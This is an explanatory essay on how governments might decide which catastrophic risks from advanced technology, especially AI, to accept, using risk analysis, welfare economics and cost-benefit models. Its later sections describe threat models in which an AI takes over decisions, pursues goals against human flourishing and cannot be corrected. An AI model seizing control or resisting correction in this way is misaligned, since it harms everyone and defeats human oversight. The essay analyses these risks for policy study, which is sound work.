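# How to decide which catastrophic risks from advanced technology to accept

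## What has to be decided, and the basic concepts

A government facing a new technology that might kill a very large number of people can allow it, delay it, limit its use, fund work to make it safer, or forbid it. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear power, particle colliders and research on dangerous pathogens, and now face it over advanced artificial intelligence. A catastrophic risk is a chance of an event that kills or ruins a very large number of people, up to everyone. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Engineers, economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed ways of deciding which of these risks to accept, but their proposals conflict, partly because the facts are uncertain and partly because the people making them care about different things.

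The example used throughout is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of anything real. Eight billion people are alive. A government can allow a certain technology now, allow it after ten years of safety work, or never allow it. The technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone if it is deployed now, and a 0.5% chance if it is deployed after the safety work. If it works, it prevents 10 million deaths a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the danger comes at the moment of deployment and that the population stays at eight billion.

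| Choice | Chance that the technology kills everyone | Deaths prevented if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 1% | 10 million a year, starting now |
| Allow after ten years of safety work | 0.5% | 10 million a year, starting in ten years |
| Never allow | 0 | None |

### Risk and expected value

The most widely used way of writing down a risk comes from the nuclear industry. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events, or scenario, gets a line in a table with its probability and damage. The risk is the whole table, written as the set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The table for "allow now" has two lines. In the first, which has a probability of 1%,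 everyone dies, which means eight billion deaths. In the second, which has a probability of 99%, the technology works, causes no deaths and prevents 10 million each year.

Risk in this sense differs from hazard, which is the source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for someone in a rowboat as for a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is much greater in the rowboat. Ten years of safety work likewise adds safeguards but doesn't remove the hazard. According to Kaplan and Garrick, safeguards can make a risk as small as we like, but never zero.

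Most people want one number rather than a table, and they usually choose the expected value, which is found by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. If we count only deaths that the technology causes, the expected toll is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, for deploying now and 40 million for deploying after ten years. Engineers often call this product the risk, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives this as a common usage.

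Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Multiplying the two equates a small chance of an enormous loss with a large chance of a modest one. For example, a 1% chance of eight billion deaths has the same expected toll as the certain death of 80 million people. But in the first case there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does, while in the second, 80 million people die and 99% of humanity survives.

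They proposed instead drawing a curve that shows, for each number of deaths, the probability of at least that many. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American government assessment of nuclear power, includes such curves for air crashes and dam failures. These slope downwards because small accidents are more frequent than large ones. By contrast, the curve for "allow now" would be flat at 1% from one death to eight billion, then drop to zero.

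One common defence of using expected value despite the lost detail is that gains and losses average out over many similar choices, so whoever follows it does best in the long run. That defence is weak here, because after an extinction nobody would be left to make further choices. Other defences do not depend on repetition. They rest on conditions that any consistent set of preferences over gambles should arguably meet. These conditions imply that a rational agent maximises the expected value of something, though not necessarily of lives saved.

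Kaplan and Garrick also argued, independently of their definition of risk, that no risk is acceptable when considered alone. A rational person runs a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not even then if the same benefits are available at lower risk for little extra cost. Whether a 1% risk is too high therefore depends on the alternatives. This view rules out a fixed ceiling on risk that applies whatever the benefits, which some regulators and philosophers favour.

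### When the probability is itself in doubt

The example assumes a probability of 1%. A real government would have to estimate that figure, and could not do so by counting how often the event happens. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. They define probability by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If someone is exactly as confident that an event will happen as that they will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower, they give the event a probability of 0.632. Defined this way, a probability can apply to something that will happen once or never.

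It can even apply to scenarios nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that any list of accidents is incomplete and that the unlisted ones worried them. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst can add a line to the table marked "other" and estimate it from the fact that no such accident has yet happened, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They added, correctly, that the alternatives to reactors have unlisted dangers too. A world that never allows the invented technology also has its own unlisted dangers, but these dangers need not be equally deadly under every option.

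The longer an accident-free record is, the stronger the evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then sees n deployments without disaster. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of disaster at the next deployment is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 98 clean deployments to bring the chance down to 1%. A government deciding on a new technology has no deployments to go on, and the formula then gives one half. Hardly anyone would believe that figure, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

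Kaplan and Garrick show such doubt by drawing a family of curves instead of one, so that an analyst can be, say, 90% confident that the true frequency lies below a given curve. Suppose the government thinks it equally likely that the real chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, and the expected toll is still 80 million. But further research might show which figure is right. The average doesn't reflect that possibility, which matters when one of the options is to wait.

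Deep uncertainty means that no single set of probabilities is well supported, including any probabilities an analyst might assign to rival estimates. If one competent group puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, the expected toll ranges from 8 million to 800 million, and there is no agreed way to decide how much weight each group deserves. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, which leaves little room for such cases. Their view is roughly true for equipment with a long operating history, because data gradually outweigh the analysts' first assumptions, but those assumptions largely determine the estimates for a technology without a history. Risk and deep uncertainty differ in degree, and people disagree about where particular technologies fall.

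### Ranking outcomes for a whole society

Even with every probability settled, someone has to decide which outcomes are better. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for society based on every individual's welfare. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, describes an outcome as a list of numbers, one per person, each measuring how well that person's whole life goes. These numbers must be comparable between people, so a 20 has to mean the same level of welfare for everyone.

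Take three people, Anna, Boris and Chloe, and two policies, again invented.

| | Anna | Boris | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| Policy B | 35 | 60 | 70 | 165 |

A utilitarian adds up the numbers and chooses A. Someone who puts the worst off first chooses B, because Anna has 35 under B and only 20 under A. No further fact about the three people would settle the disagreement. Adler calls the choice between such rules an ethical one.

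Each rule can give awkward results. Moving 10 units from Chloe to Anna under policy A narrows the gap between them without changing the total, so a utilitarian sees no improvement. The rule that puts the worst off first, which economists call leximin in its full version, can accept a large loss to one person for a small gain to the worst off. For example, a policy C might leave Anna with 21, Boris with 60 and Chloe with 22. Leximin ranks it above A because the worst-off person gains one unit, even though Chloe loses 78.

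Adler defends a view in between, prioritarianism, on which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian transforms each number with a function that rises ever more slowly, then adds the results. A still wins with square roots, by 22.2 to 22.0, but B wins with logarithms, which favour the badly off more strongly. So two prioritarians can disagree about Anna and Chloe if they use different functions.

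The outcomes in the government's example are also uncertain. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on regulating risks of death, Adler (2025) treats each policy as a gamble, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so he needs a rule for ranking gambles as well as one for ranking outcomes. For nearly the whole book he assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. This is reasonable for air pollution limits or seat belts, but not for extinction, which also determines whether anyone is born afterwards.

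Social welfare functions are part of social choice theory. List's *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the field as the study of procedures for combining individuals' votes, preferences, judgments or welfare into a collective result, and traces it to the work of Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century. The government in the example might need several such procedures. Officials could compare the welfare of everyone affected, a panel of specialists could pool their probabilities, and a parliament could vote.

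Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, apply social welfare functions to AI as a standard for whether a system serves society or only the company that runs it. They regard this as an ideal that nobody can fully reach, because Arrow's theorem shows that there is no generally satisfactory way to turn individual preferences into a complete social ranking. They propose acting instead on the partial ranking that people do agree on. In the invented case, almost everyone would prefer a 0.5% chance of extinction to a 1% chance if nothing else changed, but they may not agree on whether that improvement is worth ten years of waiting.

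### Why catastrophe strains ordinary policy tools

These methods were developed for power plants, medicines and roads, and they work best where accidents are common enough to count. To estimate how often a turbine will shut down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick combine the plant's own operating years with those of similar plants. Human extinction has no such record, and nobody would survive to use one. Lesser AI disasters pose a similar problem. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey covering the most advanced general-purpose systems, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that missing historical data make it harder to estimate the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The obvious fallback is to ask experts for their probabilities, but Ziosi and colleagues say the limits of this approach in the field are still underexplored.

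Ordinary regulation also relies on correcting its mistakes. A regulator approves a product, compares the results with the forecast, and orders a recall if the forecast was wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe guidance that would have AI developers do much the same, including withdrawing models from the market. This approach works only if people survive the mistake. Smaller accidents may give warning, and a prudent government would study them closely, but they may not come first.

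A chance of extinction puts every living person at risk, so regulators cannot leave anyone out of their calculations. For other risks they can usually leave out most of the population. Adler counts it as a practical advantage of the utilitarian and prioritarian rules that they allow this, since people whom a policy does not affect drop out of the comparison. Nobody can move away from the danger of extinction, and nobody would remain afterward to pay or receive compensation. A company that deploys the technology therefore imposes on everyone else alive what economists call an externality, an effect they have neither agreed to nor been paid for.

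The decision is hard because the technology's benefits are also large. In the example, each year without a working technology means 10 million deaths that it could have prevented, and the people who die have as much at stake as anyone the disaster would kill.

### The main views and where they part

There are five broad views on how to make such decisions. Cost-benefit analysts put a money value on every gain and loss and look for the largest net benefit. They value reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay for small cuts in that risk. Those who stress future generations want to count the people who will never live if humanity dies out. Supporters of fixed limits would set a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits. Advocates of precaution think that when probabilities are unknown, the possibility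 of catastrophe alone can be reason enough to hold back. Some philosophers ask whether a government could justify its choice to each exposed person separately, without adding up gains and losses across people. Many people combine these views. A cost-benefit analyst can include future generations, for instance, and a regulator can apply cost-benefit analysis below a fixed limit.

One disagreement is whether the death of everyone is eight billion times as bad as one death, worse than that, or not something to judge by adding up deaths. Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument that welfare should simply be summed. Another disagreement is how much to trust a probability estimate like 1% when no record of past events supports it.

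The last question is who has the right to decide. In American civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues found in their April 2026 survey that AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. When a system crosses a threshold, some developers stop development or withhold release, while others add safeguards and continue.

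## Cost-benefit analysis: what reducing a catastrophic risk is worth

Governments decide whether to build a crash barrier by comparing its cost with the number of deaths it should prevent, without knowing whose deaths they will be. Cost-benefit analysts would treat catastrophes the same way, because someone who dies of an engineered virus loses as much as someone who dies on a motorway. If a transport department will pay $10 million to prevent one expected road death, it makes little sense for the same government to refuse to pay $2 million to prevent an expected death from a pandemic or an AI disaster, since that spending would prevent more expected deaths per dollar.

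The argument does not assume that extinction is uniquely terrible or that people not yet born matter morally. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, used the monetary value of a life to argue for spending heavily to reduce catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley cite his book as a precedent in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and do the calculation for the United States.

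### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) for this group is therefore $10 million. The VSL is the rate at which these people would trade money for small changes in risk, not a sum for which any of them would agree to die.

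Economists estimate the rate by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, or by observing what people do. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting risk at a rate of $10 million per life. Purchases of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets provide similar evidence. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The March 2026 update to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and real incomes have risen.

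These values add up quickly when a risk threatens everyone. In the invented example, suppose the government could cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5% by spending money instead of waiting ten years. For a country of 100 million people, that would prevent 500,000 expected deaths at home, a benefit of $5 trillion at $10 million per death prevented.

### A programme costing $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. At least five-ninths of the world's population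 would die in such a catastrophe, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then price a list of measures for the decade, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They allow $400 billion for these measures, which add up to about $320 billion. More than nine-tenths of the $320 billion goes to biological threats, and at most $10 billion goes to AI.

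Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying by five-ninths gives each American a reduction of about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives saved, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate the White House's regulatory office prescribes, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

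The programme passes at these deliberately cautious values, and it passes easily at the ones Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable.

| Cut in risk (points) | Value per life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 (they say "over 5") |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

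Most of the inputs come from government guidance, budgets or published estimates, but the size of the cut in risk is purely a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They think it is a low bar for the programme to prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, which is a cut of 0.1 percentage points. On Ord's estimates it probably is, since 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk. But their preferred cut of 0.5 points would be more than a quarter of that risk. And if the true risk were a tenth of Ord's figure, even 0.1 points would be more than half of the total.

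The judgment has some room for error. With the cautious values for money and time, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and with the more favourable values, by about 0.025. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley also make an argument that doesn't depend on an estimate of an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this reduction would cut the risk by a fifth. This argument is the most solid part of their case, and the benefit would cover most of the programme's cost, but nobody can make the same argument for AI, which has no comparable record of disasters.

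### Whether voters would accept it

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out for a political reason. If the loss of everyone who might ever live is overwhelmingly bad, as many longtermists hold, then governments should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Posner had made a similar point. A government that tried this would lose its voters' support. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it seldom justifies asking them for much more than is in their interest. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and that this share alone exceeds the cost.

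They would also measure concern for the future by what people are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. They argue that longtermists should try to persuade people to want such things, but should not lobby for more than people want.

This is a good argument that a cost-benefit policy is easier to sustain than one that demands great sacrifices, but it does not show that voters would back the programme. The programme costs about $1,200 per American, and people who think the danger is imaginary would not think that worth paying.

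Shulman and Thornley also expect little institutional resistance, because American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since the Reagan administration. That practice now looks less secure. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the lives that new clean air rules save by reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the practice rests on executive orders and that the Clean Air Act does not require it. According to Carrier Management (2026), the economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told reporters that abandoning it would undermine the rationale for all health and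 safety regulation. An agency that finds the evidence on air pollution too uncertain to put a money value on is unlikely to accept an estimated 0.1-point cut in the risk of global catastrophe. But it still has to decide how strict its rules should be, and if it leaves a benefit out of the calculation, it can easily end up treating that benefit as zero.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by cutting back economic activity to avoid it. If the risk from AI is at least as large, similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

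His main argument uses the VSL. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is around 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a rule in which *s* is the share of income spent on safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

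Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, which means 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999% or less. He assumes a 1% risk, well below the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

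In the fuller model, effectiveness changes as spending grows. The baseline risk is 1%, and half of that cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other main inputs too. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, and it was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

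In 33% of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The best amount in the baseline case also drops to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's starting value of $10 million per life. At that value, cutting the risk by 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. By the ordinary test, the baseline spending costs more than it is worth. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns only about 40 cents. The model seems to produce such a high figure because it counts all ten years of payments when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year of them as a cost. If so, the 8.1% average is also too high, and the 1.8% from the simple rule is a one-time payment of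 that share of a year's income, about $1,000 per person.

The broader claim can still hold, because it doesn't depend on the baseline. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points. Spending 1% of GDP, or roughly $310 billion a year, would have to lower it by about 0.09 points. If the risk is 1%, those reductions would cut it by 3% and 9%. Cuts of that size are plausible, but the spending would not achieve them under the baseline's assumption about effectiveness.

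### How far the method carries over

Economists measure the VSL on risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid one of 1%, and could hardly pay $1 million to avoid one of 10%. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case is fairly safe from this objection, because the reduction they value is 5.5 in 10,000 per person, only about five times the usual size. Jones extrapolates further. In his model, each further dollar of spending reduces welfare more as consumption falls, so he doesn't simply multiply a small payment by a hundred, but his $10 million VSL still comes from small risks.

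In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) doubts that society values avoiding extinction at the sum of what it pays to avoid individual deaths. Her example is defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She roughly estimates that the United States spent up to $3 billion to lower the chance of losing its population, over ten years, by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark value of a life she takes from Jones. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should not do this work.

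Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending on asteroids. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at grasping very small probabilities. She also notes that other countries can benefit without paying. This is therefore weak evidence that the VSL is the wrong standard, because neglect would also lead to low spending. It is better evidence that governments won't spend up to that standard unprompted.

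Willingness to pay also depends on income. Chevalier reports that European estimates of the VSL are about half the American ones, in line with GDP per head. A worldwide analysis that used each country's own figure would give a death in a poor country much less weight than one in a rich country. Shulman and Thornley mostly avoid the problem by counting only American lives and treating the foreign lives the programme would save as an additional reason to fund it. A government that wanted to count everyone could depart from willingness to pay, either by using a single value for all or by weighing welfare directly, as Adler does with social welfare functions.

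The largest gap is the effectiveness of safety spending. In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions Jones's figure of 0.01. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* raised a more basic worry, that many people who work on reducing AI risk believe others in the field have increased it. Jones's simulations exclude the possibility that safety spending increases risk, because his range for effectiveness starts at zero.

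Jones concedes that he cannot give the exact amount, but he said in an interview with Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, based partly on an estimate for 2020. When spending is that low, a few promising projects may justify an increase, even if nobody knows what the trillionth dollar would achieve. This is a much stronger argument for expanding the work in stages and measuring the results than for committing a fixed share of GDP for a decade.

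Both calculations also treat spending on safety as separate from the development of the technology, which goes ahead regardless. Lashkari questions this separation, because most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones takes AI's development as given here, but asked in an earlier paper what risk of extinction would be worth running for its benefits. If safety requires a ten-year delay, as in the invented example, the lives lost because of the delay count against it.

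## Accepting a risk of extinction in return for growth and longer lives

In the invented example, more people die during the ten-year delay, at 10 million a year, than the safety work is expected to save.

| Choice | Expected deaths from the disaster | Deaths during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 80 million | 0 | 80 million |
| Allow after ten years of safety work | 40 million | 100 million | 140 million |

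A government that wants the fewest expected deaths therefore allows the technology now. By this measure, a delay that lowers the risk by half a percentage point is worthwhile only if it lasts at most four years, and a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by at least 1.25 points. If the government never allows the technology, the deaths that the technology could have prevented exceed 80 million after eight years.

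The count treats every death alike. Suppose that the average person alive has 40 years left, and that the technology mostly saves old or sick people, who gain 10 years each. Allowing it now then loses 3.2 billion expected years of life and waiting loses 2.6 billion, so waiting is better. The two losses are equal if each person saved gains 16 years. A technology that stopped ageing would give people far more, and much of the case for risking extinction rests on the hope that advanced AI would stop ageing.

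### How long to run a dangerous AI

The other large benefit is economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk growth could justify. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that if humanity survives, people consume at the new level forever.

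If g is the growth rate and δ the annual risk, T years of use multiply consumption by e^(gT) and leave a survival chance of e^(−δT). Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀e^(gT)

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c. Death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer raises consumption at the rate g, which adds welfare of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more dollar. It also adds a chance δ of losing u(c). Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

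u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times a year's consumption. A value of $10 million for someone with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and yearly consumption is around $40,000 per person. If the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss in the first year of use is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the AI is worth switching on. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and their lives become worth more. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss matches the gain and society should switch the AI off. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is already 12% in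 the first year, so the AI should stay off.

The timing of the stopping point depends on risk aversion, which here means how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10. With a risk aversion of 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57% to produce the same increase.

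| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up", and nobody should take the table as advice. It does show that a small change in the assumed risk can greatly change the answer. With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk is 1% but none if it is 2%, and Jones thinks our uncertainty surely covers both figures. People with different incomes would also disagree, because in the model the poor have more to gain from growth and less to lose, so they should be more willing to gamble than the rich.

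The economy in this model stops growing when the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's work, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In the nearly logarithmic case, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tries a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because people wait longer for the growth. But the losses are around 0.4% of future welfare, and the largest gain is 3.27%.

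### Why longer lives change the answer

If risk aversion is above 1, consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of American life today scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a year with infinite consumption would score 7. Infinite consumption would therefore improve a year of life by only a sixth, which is a small gain for risking everyone's life. Living longer has no such limit, because each added year can be as good as the one before.

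Jones shows the difference with a second model, in which society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare.

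| Risk aversion | AI brings faster growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the jump in the lower two rows comes from longer lives. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, net of births, and deaths add another 1%, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present welfare. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25% risk of extinction, and growth adds a few percentage points. However, Jones assumes the halved death rate rather than estimating what AI would do for medicine.

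Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the tolerable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero, since there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk can rise above 90%, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean more people are alive at any time. In his simplest example, the number of births is constant, so doubling the lifespan doubles the population. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that gain. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself.

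### When extinction may come later

In Jones's models, society faces the danger once and is then safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow extinction to come later as well. They start with the chance p₁ that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. It then takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. Even if its goals are good at first, they may turn out to be wrong later, and with probability p₄ nobody can correct them. The total chance of doom is

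p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If each probability is one half, the result is 19%.

The good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, requires an AI that is in charge, shares human goals and stays correctable. They describe five ways it could fail to happen. The AI's goals may give no weight to people. It may pursue too narrow a measure of human welfare and neglect something vital, such as fresh water, or too broad a measure that includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth may have side effects that build up unnoticed, or the AI may stop working after people have come to depend on it. They also assume that growth cannot explode while the economy has to wait for slow human decisions, so explosive growth requires giving up control. An economist who expects large gains from AI under human control would reject that premise and see much less reason to accept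 the risk.

They then ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% would accept in return for growth of 30% a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure falls to 0.28%, and with 2 it falls to about 0.001%. They also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only later. A planner with logarithmic utility would still build it if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover, while one with a risk aversion of 1.5 would require at least 196 years.

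The figures are very low in large part because these utility functions put such a high value on life. Growiec and Prettner's results are consistent with a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 at 2. Jones uses 6 years of consumption, based on what people pay for safety. With his value in the same formula, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept a 16% chance of extinction instead of 0.28%. So Growiec and Prettner's calculation is weak evidence that a prudent society would tolerate almost no risk. Their case for spending more on safety depends less on the value of life, since even a planner who accepts a large risk would pay to reduce it.

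### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because so many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead asks what would be best for people alive now. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is decided.

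Some writers compare building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. The comparison is a fair reminder that the alternative isn't safe, but it is less apt in that a heart patient decides only for himself.

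His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

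(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on how many years people gain and how they value those years. In Bostrom's later models, a life of n years is worth n^(1−γ), where the curvature γ measures how quickly additional years lose value. The table applies this formula to the raw figures of 40 and 1,400 years, and separately shows the effects of a smaller gain and of discounting.

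| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, curvature of 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years, curvature of 0.9 | 30% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years, all equally valuable | 33% |

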